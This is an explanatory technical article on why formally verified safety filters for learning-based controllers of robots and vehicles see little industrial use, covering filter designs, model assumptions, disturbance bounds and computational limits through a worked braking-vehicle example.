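# Obstacles to industrial adoption of formally verified safety filters for learning-based controllers

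## What a safety filter is and what its proof covers

A safety filter is a run-time mechanism that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It passes safe commands through and alters or replaces unsafe ones. Interest in such filters has grown with the spread of learned controllers, whose behaviour comes at least partly from data. A typical example is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. If the filter had a mathematical proof of safety, a company could run a learned controller that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument would rest mainly on the filter. Few companies do so outside research and trials. The main obstacles are that the proof depends on a model of the machine, that it holds only in specified operating conditions, and that fitting it into existing certification work takes time and money.

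### Why engineers do not simply test or verify the controller

Learned controllers handle machines and tasks for which control laws are hard to write by hand. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) credits simulated data and parallel computing with extending reinforcement learning to systems with many variables and abrupt, non-smooth dynamics. It also lists the guarantees for each family of methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no knowledge of the machine's dynamics, the entry is "none intrinsic".

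Testing cannot easily supply what is missing because the failures that matter are rare. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of test miles for automated driving. The target is even harder to meet in aviation, where commercial aircraft must satisfy strict safety constraints under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours. Retraining adds to the problem because it produces a new controller, to which the old test results may not apply.

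One can also try to prove the network itself safe. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried this on two networks trained to drive a simulated car on a highway. They derived the conditions for safe driving from a proved model, then searched exhaustively for states in which the network would violate them, and found numerous counterexamples. The search takes heavy computation. Because most network verifiers cannot handle the non-linear arithmetic of realistic driving conditions, the team used its own tool. Direct verification is therefore possible for some networks, but it is laborious and may show that the controller is unsafe.

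A filter avoids the problem by separating safety from performance. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that an ideal filter, which blocks only commands that would make failure unavoidable, does not reduce achievable performance. The task controller can then ignore safety, as if it were driving a machine that could not fail. Engineers can also retrain the controller without redoing the safety proof. Hsu and colleagues add that nobody can compute the ideal filter for most robots of practical interest, so real designs give up some performance. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter raises confidence in safety but does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller.

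### Safe sets and invariance

The state of a machine is the list of quantities that determine how it will move next. For a car heading towards a wall, position and speed are enough. Some states are harmful in themselves, such as being in the wall. Others are not yet harmful but make harm unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

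A safe set contains no harmful state, and from every state in it some admissible control can keep the machine inside forever. Control theorists call the second property invariance. Although it concerns unlimited time, it can be checked at the boundary of the set. Suppose a function h of the state is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. By Nagumo's theorem (1942), given some smoothness, the machine stays inside if and only if h never decreases at the boundary.

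Real machines are also affected by wind, worn parts and modelling error. Designers usually assume a limit on the combined effect of these, called the disturbance bound, and require invariance under every disturbance within it. A probabilistic version allows the machine to leave the set with a small probability.

It is often easy to find a safe set but harder to find a useful one. A robot that never moves is collision-free in a static room, and Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not find a provably safe gap in the traffic. Conservatism means that a filter forbids some safe behaviour because its safe set is smaller than it could be.

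### Four designs and one braking car

Hess and colleagues compare filter designs on a problem small enough to solve by hand. A vehicle 8 m from an obstacle approaches it at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The stand-in for a learned controller always commands zero acceleration, so without a filter the vehicle would hit the obstacle. The model of the vehicle is exact, and there are no disturbances.

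Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 5), so the largest safe set is all states in which the remaining distance d is at least v²/10. At 6 m/s, any filter must begin to brake by the time 3.6 m remain.

The oldest design is the switching filter, known in computer science as the Simplex architecture. It needs a safe set and a backup controller, which is a simple, trusted controller that keeps the machine inside that set. A monitor tracks the state, letting the learned controller's commands through while the state is inside the set and switching to the backup at the boundary. Here the vehicle coasts for 4.4 m, or about 0.73 seconds, and then brakes at full force until it stops at the obstacle. The backup only has to stop the vehicle, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a backup does not have to match what the advanced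 controller can do.

If the learned controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, control can switch rapidly between it and the backup, which engineers call chattering. The usual remedy is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time. A variant of switching, presented in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), checks the backup's planned behaviour at run time instead of requiring advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

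Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set. It treats safety as a game in which the control acts to avoid harm and the disturbance acts to cause it. A computer works backwards through the game on a grid of states and gives each state a value, which is the smallest margin to harm the machine will ever have under optimal control. States with a value of zero or more form the largest safe set. For the vehicle, the value at the start is 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 m, the clearance that would remain if it braked at once. The resulting filter lets commands through while the value is positive and applies the best safe control when it reaches zero, so it too acts at 3.6 m. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which restricts the method to small systems.

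A control barrier function removes the abrupt switch. It is a function h, non-negative on the safe set, whose rate of decrease the filter limits. The rule is

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on it not at all. At every instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem: among the commands u that the machine can execute and that satisfy the rule, find the one that minimises ½‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the learned controller's command. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does in many machines, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve fast.

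Hess and colleagues use h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = 2h. At a constant 6 m/s, h falls by 6 m every second. The rule permits that only while h is at least 3 m, so the filter first acts when 6.6 m remain. From there the required braking is 5(1 − 2h/v), which starts at zero and stays below the full 5 m/s² as long as h is positive. The ride is smoother, but the filter intervenes 3 m earlier than it has to. A steeper α reduces that margin, and with α(h) = 4h the filter would first intervene at 5.1 m.

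Choosing h takes skill. The obvious candidate, the distance d alone, fails here because its rate of change depends on speed but not directly on braking. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes the same difficulty for robots that take torque commands, where a limit on position needs a more complex barrier.

The predictive safety filter computes its safe set while the machine runs. The designer supplies only a small terminal set that is plainly safe, such as standing still in front of the obstacle. At each step the filter takes the proposed command, predicts the next state and searches for a plan, meaning a sequence of further commands that leads from that state into the terminal set without passing through a harmful state. If a plan exists, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise it applies the nearest command for which one exists. The proof is by induction. If a plan existed at the last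 step, the rest of it is still valid now, and the machine can remain in the terminal set at its end. The machine never has to carry out the plan, as long as one exists at every step.

In the example, the filter decides every 0.05 seconds and looks 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, ahead. Stopping from 6 m/s takes 1.2 seconds, so a stopping plan exists until late in the approach. The vehicle covers 0.3 m per step, and the filter must act at 3.8 m because one more step at full speed would leave only 3.5 m, too little to stop. The vehicle cannot stop within the 1.5-second horizon from speeds above 7.5 m/s, so the filter cannot certify it at 8 m/s, even with a clear kilometre ahead.

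| Design | What the designer must supply | Distance left at first intervention | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (Simplex) | A safe set and a backup controller | 3.6 m | Full force at once |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model and limits; the computer finds the largest safe set | 3.6 m | Full force at once |
| Control barrier function | The function h and the rate limit α | 6.6 m | Builds up from zero |
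| Predictive safety filter | A model, a small terminal set and a horizon | 3.8 m | Partial for one step, then full |

The switching filter does well here only because its set is the largest possible. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (2023), Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues tested the designs on a simulated inverted pendulum and gave the switching filter a set derived from a standard linear controller, as a practising engineer might. For six seconds the incoming commands alternated between full torque in each direction. Every filter kept the pendulum within its limits. The switching filter chattered, and its set covered a small part of the permitted states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gave a much larger set with less chatter, and the barrier function gave smooth commands on a smaller set. The predictive filter altered the commands least when it had a 20-step horizon, but it needed far more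 computation while running. With a 2-step horizon, it altered them most. All the filters intervened much more than an idealised filter that knew the future commands.

### Three things that "formally verified" can mean

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a design or program meets a stated specification. For safety filters the phrase covers three different achievements.

The most common proof shows that the safe set is invariant for a model of the machine, as in the stopping-distance argument above. Prebet and colleagues produced a stricter proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that a car on a single lane never collides with the car ahead or behind, however long the trip, provided that its reaction time stays under a limit, its brakes deliver at least a minimum force and neither car exceeds a top speed or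 reverses. Numerical methods give weaker guarantees. In the pendulum study, the Hamilton-Jacobi set needed an extra margin to absorb approximation errors. General tools for machine-checked proofs are still at an early stage. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents a library of basic theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

A proof can also cover the filter's algorithm by showing that its check keeps the machine in the set. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car at position p > 0 whose controller picks a velocity v at least every T seconds. The car's position stays positive if p + Tv > 0 at each choice. The ModelPlex method automatically derives such run-time checks from the proved model, with a proof that the model's safety guarantee carries over to any controller that passes the check. The induction argument for predictive filters and the safety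 proof for Black-Box Simplex also cover the algorithm.

Neither proof covers the code. The check p + Tv > 0 is a statement about real numbers, but a processor rounds, and a programmer may write the check incorrectly. A further proof must show that the running program implements the algorithm. VeriPhy, described in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), turns a model proved in KeYmaera X into machine code through a chain of proofs that includes the arithmetic. In *HELIX* (2026), Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues start from a mathematical formula and prove each of several translations down to LLVM IR, a low-level language that ordinary compilers turn into machine code. They apply this to a safety monitor for a robot and leave the last step, from LLVM IR to the processor, to other projects. For factory equipment, *HyPLC* (2019) translates proved models into code for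 programmable logic controllers, the standard industrial control computers.

A vendor who calls a filter "formally verified" may have any one of these proofs without the others. None of them covers the filter's inputs. *Physical AI* lists what a filter needs besides a correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

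### The conditions around the proof

In safety engineering, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which designers intend an automated system to operate safely, such as road type, weather or payload. Hsu and colleagues treat the assumptions behind a filter's proof, including its disturbance bound, as part of this domain. On their account, a proof rules out only a stated class of failures, and only under stated conditions.

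Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, and sectors such as road vehicles and machinery have their own versions. Under these standards, developers must identify hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptably low. A filter helps by making dangerous situations controllable, but it cannot identify the hazards and does not define the operational design domain (ODD).

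Certification is the decision that a system conforms to the criteria or standards for its class. A proof can serve as evidence for that decision, but the certifying body still has to accept the proof's assumptions, the hardware, the sensors and the development process.

### What counts as adoption

Safety filters are widespread in industry if the term includes any device that overrides unsafe commands, such as a speed governor, a torque limiter or an interlock that keeps lift doors shut while the lift is moving. Engineers design these devices by hand, usually without an invariance proof, and the controllers they guard are mostly conventional.

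Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance, the aerospace name for such architectures, as "emerging as the dominant approach" to safety in real-world autonomous systems, but they define it broadly. Many of their examples are research platforms, such as a swarm of laboratory robots that outside researchers can operate remotely. Their leading operational case, a ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16, supervises a human pilot. A narrower test is more informative for judging industrial adoption, and few systems pass it: the controller must be learned, the filter must have at least a proved safe set, and the machine must be in regular service.

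Hess and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the literature on methods and standards. They find that formally verified filters have proved useful in systems with low-dimensional dynamics and well-structured operating domains, but that broad industrial use still depends on clearly defined safety requirements, validated assumptions about disturbances and operating conditions, and methods that scale. This is an expert judgement about readiness, since they did not count installations. They expect filters to reduce testing and certification effort, but say it is an open question by how much. They warn that for a complex or uncertain machine, certifying the safe set can take about as much effort as validating the control function itself.

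## Why the guarantee depends on a model of the machine

A proof of invariance for a safety filter shows that, under five assumptions, the filter keeps the machine's state in a safe set for all future time, whatever the learned controller commands. The first assumption is that the machine moves according to ẋ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, u the command and d the disturbance. The others are that d never leaves a stated set D, that the actuators can deliver every command in a stated set U, that the filter receives the true state, and that the machine starts inside the safe set.

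These conditions all concern the machine and its surroundings, not the learned controller. Real systems generally deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the deviation is significant. The machine may still be safe, but the theorem is no longer evidence that it is.

Designers also plan for the machine leaving the safe set despite the filter. A disturbance can push it into a state from which a predictive filter finds no valid plan. Wabersich and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to let the plan break the limits at a high numerical penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the machine is not guaranteed to get back to safety. Hobbs and colleagues suggest switching to a stabilising backup controller whenever the state is outside the set. Both precautions are sensible, but neither restores the formal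 guarantee.

### The robust barrier condition

In its standard form the barrier rule ḣ ≥ −α(h) ignores disturbances. The robust version in Hobbs and colleagues applies to machines with the equation of motion ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w, where w is a disturbance from a bounded set W. The filter must find a command u for which

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g₁(x)u + ∇h·g₂(x)w + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every w in W.

The gradient ∇h converts the machine's motion into the rate of change of h. The term with f, the drift, is the rate at which h would change with no command and no disturbance. It is negative for a vehicle coasting toward an obstacle, because the distance between them shrinks. The term with u is the command's contribution, the only one the filter can influence. The term with w is the disturbance's contribution. The filter computes the command without the value of w, so that command has to work against the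 worst case in W. The allowance α(h) is the same as in the standard rule. It is zero at the boundary, so the actuators must offset the drift and the worst disturbance together there.

"For every w" means infinitely many conditions. If W has flat sides and corners, the filter only needs to check the corners, and the optimisation stays small enough to run on the machine. Theorists choose such sets partly for convenience. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for example, assumes a disturbance set that is closed, bounded and convex and contains zero. Somebody still has to determine how large that set is for a particular machine.

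In the braking example, the extra term increases the distance the vehicle must keep. Let w be an unwanted forward acceleration of up to 1 m/s², roughly the pull of gravity on a 10% downhill gradient. The brakes provide 5 m/s², which leaves at least 4 m/s² for slowing down. The old barrier h = d − v²/10 now fails because h can keep falling at the boundary even under full braking. Using h = d − v²/8 fixes this and moves the boundary at 6 m/s from 3.6 m to 4.5 m. The vehicle must keep the extra 0.9 m on level roads too, where the disturbance is absent.

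### Braking with the wrong model

Suppose the designer made no such allowance. The filter assumes braking of 5 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The switching filter waits until 3.6 m remain before braking, but the vehicle needs 6²/(2 × 4) = 4.5 m to stop from 6 m/s. It reaches the obstacle at √(36 − 2 × 4 × 3.6), or about 2.7 m/s, even though the proof is correct and the software has no bug.

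A cautious designer could assume 3 m/s² instead. The table gives the outcome for each assumption if the filter brakes at full force once it intervenes.

| Braking assumed | Filter acts at | If brakes deliver 5 m/s² | If brakes deliver 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 3.6 m | Stops at the obstacle | Hits it at 2.7 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 4.5 m | Stops 0.9 m short | Stops at the obstacle |
| 3 m/s² | 6.0 m | Stops 2.4 m short | Stops 1.5 m short |

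The cautious filter is safe in both cases, but with good brakes it leaves 2.4 m more room than necessary on every approach. This extra distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 12 m/s it is 9.6 m. A filter like this may be useless for a forklift that has to reach a shelf. Extending the guarantee to more machines and conditions requires a more conservative filter, unless better knowledge of the machine narrows the range the filter has to cover.

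A filter with some safety margin may happen to stay safe despite a modelling error. The barrier filter from the earlier example, with α(h) = 2h, starts braking at 6.6 m. If the worn brakes deliver the commanded braking up to a limit of 4 m/s², the vehicle stops in time. If they deliver four-fifths of whatever the filter commands, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. Both faults fit the description "maximum braking of 4 m/s²", so a margin that worked in one test may fail on a machine with a different fault.

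### What measurements can establish

Engineers can estimate the disturbance bound from measurements of the machine, but measurements alone can't guarantee it. A worst-case bound must hold in every state the machine may visit, and tests cover only finitely many. Between the tested states, the model error could be any size unless something limits how fast it changes from one state to another.

The usual assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the error changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state or conditions. If the brakes fall 0.2 m/s² short of the model at 10 °C, and L is 0.05 m/s² per degree, then at 0 °C they fall short by at most 0.7 m/s². Data cannot supply L, because the rate at which the error changed between two measurements is only a lower bound on it. For example, a patch of ice can change the friction more in one metre than it changed over the previous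 kilometre.

A model of motion predicts rates of change, which sensors often do not measure directly. Using data from a Segway, Wabersich and colleagues show that numerically differentiating the recorded state amplified the noise. Smoothing the record first roughly halved the accumulated error but erased fine detail. They conclude that in most real settings it is impossible to learn a system completely. External disturbances such as wind and changing road friction often have no structure to learn, so data can only provide an estimate of their size.

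Gaussian-process regression is a popular way to turn data into an error bound. It treats the unknown model error as a random function and uses measurements to narrow down which functions are plausible. At each state it returns a best estimate and a standard deviation, and the designer takes a band of β standard deviations around the estimate. With a constant β, the common choice, the band contains the true error with the chosen probability at any single state. A filter needs the band to hold at all states simultaneously, because the designer cannot know in advance which states the machine will visit. Wabersich and colleagues note that a β large enough for this usually requires prior knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant, and can be too conservative to use.

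The method also needs a kernel, which describes in advance how the error varies from state to state, and a model of the measurement noise. Mistakes in prior choices like these can be hard to notice. In their comparison of learned models, Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, which builds its model from a fixed list of functions, becomes overconfident if the list is wrong. For example, a brake model with no term for temperature, fitted to a thousand cold stops, would give a narrow error band but be wrong on a long descent, when the brakes are hot.

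Neural networks can represent more complicated errors but do not come with error bounds. Schoellig and colleagues list deterministic bounds for these networks, which rely on regularity assumptions such as Lipschitz constants, and uncertainty estimates from approximate inference. If a learned model has no explicit bound, designers often tighten the safety limits by hand until violations stop, according to Wabersich and colleagues. This tuning may work well in practice but does not guarantee safety under untested conditions.

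### From "always" to "with probability 1 − δ"

Many learning-based filters therefore promise safety with a stated probability. Wabersich and colleagues argue that a robust filter built on the error band keeps the machine safe for all time if the band contains the true model error at every state and command. If the band does this with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine is safe for all time with at least that probability.

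This δ is the chance that the learning step produced a wrong band, not a failure rate per hour. If a manufacturer fits a separate model to each of 100 machines with δ = 0.01, it should be prepared for about one machine to have a wrong band, which stays wrong until someone refits the model. Making δ very small widens the band. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution, about two standard deviations cover 95% of them, but leaving out only one in a billion takes about six. Few data sets contain any evidence about errors that rare, so a δ that small would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

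Some methods guarantee only that the band is valid with probability 1 − δ at each decision separately. At 100 decisions a second and δ = 0.01, the band may be wrong once a second on average. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the machine also has to be near the boundary and the error has to push it outwards. But invariance requires the condition to hold at every step, which a per-decision probability does not guarantee.

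A probabilistic guarantee can still be useful in functional safety. According to Hess and colleagues, the developer must then show that the resulting probability of harm is below the acceptance criterion. In their analysis, an ideal filter reduces the probability of an uncontrollable event to zero. They call this "an idealization" because the disturbance set and the measurements only approximate reality.

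### Wear, payload and the measured state

A factory builds thousands of machines that run for years, so a model that fits only the prototype is not enough. Wabersich and colleagues point out that cars of the same type share the same equations but differ in their parameters because of manufacturing tolerances, wear and replacement parts. Identifying each car's parameters in a laboratory is difficult and costly. A single bound for the whole fleet avoids that work, but it has to cover the worst car, which reduces the performance of every other car.

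Payload has the same effect within a single day. If a vehicle's brakes exert a fixed maximum force, a load that raises its mass by a quarter reduces its braking from 5 to 4 m/s². A full pallet can therefore cause the collision above even if no parts are worn.

The filter also acts on a measured state, and the measurement is never exact. Hess and colleagues assume a perfectly measured state to isolate the effect of disturbances, and Wabersich and colleagues do the same for simplicity. Without this assumption, the designer has to shrink the safe set by the largest possible estimation error. Suppose the vehicle's sensors can be wrong by up to 0.3 m in distance and 0.2 m/s in speed. At a measured 6 m/s, the true speed may be 6.2 m/s, which takes 3.84 m to stop, so the filter must act when the measured distance is about 4.1 m instead of 3.6 m. A delay of a tenth of a second adds another 0.6 m.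 Common estimators report a standard deviation rather than a hard limit, which brings back the problem of δ. The margin also covers only errors in a detected obstacle's position, not obstacles that perception misses.

### Who would own the model

A theory paper can assume a disturbance bound, but in a company someone has to be responsible for it. The manufacturer knows the brake design and its tolerances, the integrator chooses the load and the sensors, and the operator sees the wear and fits the spare parts. The supplier of the learned controller may know none of these things. The information required for the proof is therefore split among several parties, none of which has an obvious reason to vouch for all of it.

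Wabersich and colleagues count deriving, identifying and verifying accurate models among the most time-consuming tasks in designing safety-critical controllers. Hobbs and colleagues observe that building a more elaborate model can be exhausting and that the result is sometimes less accurate than the simple model it replaces.

The most manageable approach is probably to keep the model small and check its assumptions during inspections. The braking proof depends on one property of the brakes, the minimum deceleration they provide at full load. A maintenance manual can require mechanics to test this periodically and take the vehicle out of service if it fails. This is much harder for a legged robot or an aircraft, where the proof depends on many interacting quantities that a workshop can't test one at a time.

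### Robust and adaptive filters

Control theorists have several ways to address the modelling problem. Robust barrier functions guard against all of the uncertainty, with the drawback already seen in the braking example, but they need to know its bound in advance. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) drops that requirement in its problem statement and allows unbounded disturbances. However, brakes of limited force cannot protect a vehicle from an arbitrarily strong push, so a guarantee in that setting cannot take the usual worst-case form.

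Adaptive filters estimate the unknown quantities while the machine runs and become less cautious as the estimate improves. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) starts from a filter that predicts where a trusted backup controller would take the machine. The prediction relies on a model with unknown parameters, including some that determine how strongly the actuators respond. The filter makes this prediction with the current estimates and tightens its safety conditions by a certified bound on the estimation error. The safety proof holds under limited actuation, which matters for real brakes and motors.

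The guarantee still depends on the assumption that the equations are right and only their parameters are unknown. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier family of adaptive filters, which represent the model error as a known matrix multiplied by unknown constants. In the simulation, a robot had to follow a circle that ran through a spherical obstacle while an unmodelled force pushed it away from or towards the centre. With the correct matrix and careful tuning, the adaptive filter kept the robot out of the obstacle as long as the force law stayed fixed. When the force varied sinusoidally over time, the values the filter treated as constant changed too, and the robot spent 42.5% of the run inside the obstacle.

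### Learning the model error during operation

Pan and colleagues propose to learn the error without assuming its form in advance. Their filter keeps a simple known model and adds a small neural network to account for whatever the model leaves out. The network trains continuously on recent data, producing a new version about twice a second. A separate process tests the current network on new data it has not trained on, and sets the margin to a high quantile of the recent prediction errors. This technique is a form of conformal prediction that gives newer data more weight. The filter solves the barrier optimisation a hundred times a second, assuming the worst error within the margin.

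The method needs the true model error in order to score its predictions, and nobody can measure that directly. Pan and colleagues offer two ways around this. One approximates the error from differences between successive states, and its validity depends on how good that approximation is. The other has a theorem behind it, with the margin

½(L_h l_h + L_t l_t) + (L_h + 2)q.

Here q is the measured bound on the error in predicted states, L_h and L_t are the Lipschitz constants of the learned and the true model error, and l_h and l_t are those of the predicted and the true trajectory. The designer can limit L_h when building the network, but L_t belongs to the unknown part of the machine, so the formula still depends on the smoothness assumption that data could not supply.

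The choice of margin also affects how cautious the filter is. In the simulation with the time-varying force, the online filter with the approximate margin kept the robot 0.36 m from the obstacle on average. With the theorem's margin, the distance was 2.62 m, more than the 1.59 m of the ordinary robust filter that the method should improve on. The confidence level was 60%, because higher levels made the robot too cautious at the start. That level applies to one prediction at a time, so it does not by itself give a 60% chance of staying safe throughout a run. In flight tests with a small drone, the team used a 90% level and the approximate margin, and the drone still left its safe set at times.

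According to *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), fitting a model and then learning a safety certificate from it compounds the errors of both steps. The paper instead proposes learning a single function of state and command, which the filter can evaluate without predicting the machine's motion. This removes the modeling error, but the function can still be wrong because it is learned from finite data.

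### Filters without a model

A more radical response is to design the filter without any equations for the particular machine. In *A model-free approach to control barrier functions using funnel control*, Lanza, Köhler and colleagues (2025) require the machine's output y to stay within a distance ψ(t) of a reference path, inside a tube called the funnel. Their barrier is b = ½(ψ² − e²), where e is the distance from the path. The command pushes back towards the path with strength k·e/b, where the designer chooses the constant k.

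This law uses no property of the machine. It works because b shrinks to zero at the edge of the funnel, so the push grows without limit and eventually overcomes any bounded force. For a funnel that extends 1 m to each side of its center and k = 1, the push is 9.5 units at 0.9 m from the center and almost 100 units at 0.99 m.

The proof still assumes that the machine has as many inputs as outputs, that a push always acts in the intended direction, and that any internal motion the sensors do not measure stays bounded. The 2025 version also requires commands to act directly on the rate of change of the output. This rules out the braking vehicle, because its brakes affect its position only by changing its speed. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (Lanza, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by giving each derivative of the output its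 own funnel, and demonstrates the result on a simulated arm with seven joints. The designer now has to know how many derivatives separate command from output, and the filter has to measure all but the last. Someone must also supply a collision-free reference path.

A funnel can supervise a learned controller. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) divides the funnel into an inner region, where any controller may act within the input limits, and an outer region, where the funnel controller takes over. The paper also describes an earlier use of this idea with a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

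"Model-free" can also mean that the model is small and short-lived. The filter in *Model-Free Based Computations of Recursive Control Barrier Function* (2026) repeatedly estimates a local approximation of the dynamics and an envelope for its error, then moves the safety boundary outwards by an amount that depends on the envelope. Nobody has to maintain a plant model, but the envelope estimated from recent behaviour has to cover what happens next, and it may not adjust in time if grip is suddenly lost.

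For funnel control, the most serious gap is the treatment of actuator limits. The 2025 proof allows commands of any size, and the 2026 extension defines its barriers over the same unlimited range. With unlimited braking force, the vehicle could stop from any speed in any distance, and the safety problem would disappear. Once the 5 m/s² limit applies, the designer has to show that it is enough, which requires knowing how heavy the vehicle is, how worn its brakes are and how steep the road can get.

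## Why safe sets are hard to compute

Even with an exact model and known actuator limits, the filter needs a safe set. For the braking vehicle, we can find one with a line of algebra. Most machines have no such formula, so a computer has to search for the set, and the search becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

### Grids and the number of state variables

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability stores a value at every point of a grid over the machine's states. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need 10¹². At 8 bytes per value, the larger grid takes about 8 terabytes. An industrial arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid reaches 10¹² points with only ten per variable. Hsu and colleagues put the method's practical limit at six continuous variables.

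A finer grid also requires more time steps, because the calculation stays stable only if the time step shrinks with the spacing between points. Halving the spacing in a four-variable problem gives 16 times as many points and twice as many steps, or 32 times the work.

Wabersich and colleagues needed about a minute on a laptop to process a grid of 101 by 201 points for the two-variable pendulum. Graphics processors are far faster. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) timed a new solver on pursuit problems, in which one vehicle tries to avoid another.

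| State variables | Points per variable | Total points | Workstation processor | Embedded board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 9 ms | 29 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.92 million | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 220 ms | not reported |

A robot can therefore recompute a three-variable safe set, or a coarse four-variable one, while it moves. Computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants". At the speed of their coarse four-variable run, six variables with 31 points each would take about 15 seconds, and twelve would take more than 400 years, even if the table fitted in memory.

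The result is also an approximation. In the four-variable problems, switching from double to single precision changed up to 0.1% of the grid cells from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain. A proof that relies on the grid has to bound both the rounding error and the error from the grid spacing.

Decomposition can reduce the computation by splitting the machine into parts. Splitting a six-variable machine into two three-variable parts cuts the grid from 10¹² points to two million. This works well if the parts barely affect each other. Otherwise each part has to treat the other as a disturbance, which shrinks the safe set. Warm-starting, which begins from an earlier solution, and adaptive grids, which place points where they matter most, can also help (Hess et al.). Other methods drop the grid and compute the value only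 at the machine's current state. Some of these replace the model with a linear one and treat the error as an opponent, which gives valid but cautious answers for larger machines.

### Barrier functions under actuator limits

A control barrier function avoids the grid, but it is hard to find because every state in the safe set must have at least one command within the actuator limits that satisfies the barrier rule.

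Suppose a designer requires the vehicle to stay at least one second's travel from the obstacle, so h = d − v. Under braking b, h changes at the rate b − v. With unlimited brakes, b can always be made large enough to keep h from falling. With a limit of 5 m/s², h must fall at the boundary whenever the speed is above 5 m/s, so the set is not invariant. Above 10 m/s, the set contains states that lead to a certain collision. At 12 m/s the rule allows a gap of 12 m, but stopping takes 14.4 m. At 2 m/s it requires 2 m, although 0.4 m would be enough. This hand-made function is therefore unsafe at high speed and too cautious at low speed. Capping the speed at 5 m/s would repair the proof by making the set smaller.

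For one obstacle and one brake, the designer can find these faults on paper. With more variables, checking the rule requires searching the whole set. Wabersich and colleagues describe how to find barrier functions under input limits in a principled way as an open research question. A general method exists in principle, because the Hamilton-Jacobi value function is a valid barrier function wherever it is smooth, but computing it still requires the grid. Hsu and colleagues observe that more general construction methods scale less well.

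The simple barrier function in the pendulum study excludes many safe states. The motor's maximum torque of 3 N·m can hold the pendulum against gravity only up to about 0.15 radians from upright, half the permitted angle. The barrier function describes an ellipse that covers about 19% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed. The largest safe set covers about half of them, according to a linearised calculation, so the ellipse leaves out roughly 60% of the safe states.

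Sum-of-squares programming automates part of the search. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, cannot be negative. The designer fixes the degree of h, and the computer looks for coefficients that allow the barrier conditions to be written as sums of squares. Hess and colleagues cite successful uses in lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

The method typically requires polynomial dynamics in which the command enters linearly. The pendulum breaks this requirement because gravity acts through the sine of the angle, and a robot arm's equations contain many sines and cosines. Engineers can substitute polynomial approximations, but then the disturbance bound has to cover the approximation error. The computation also grows with the degree of the polynomials. For twelve variables, showing that a general polynomial of degree 4 is a sum of squares involves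 a matrix with 91 rows, or 1,820 rows for degree 8. If the search fails, a valid barrier function may still exist at a higher degree.

### Predictive filters and the worst-case solving time

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance, but it must search for a complete plan at every step. For an arm with seven motors and a 20-step horizon, that means finding 140 commands that stay within the actuator limits and keep every predicted state safe. The solver repeatedly improves a trial sequence until the sequence meets all the conditions. If the dynamics are non-linear, the number of iterations can vary widely from one state to the next.

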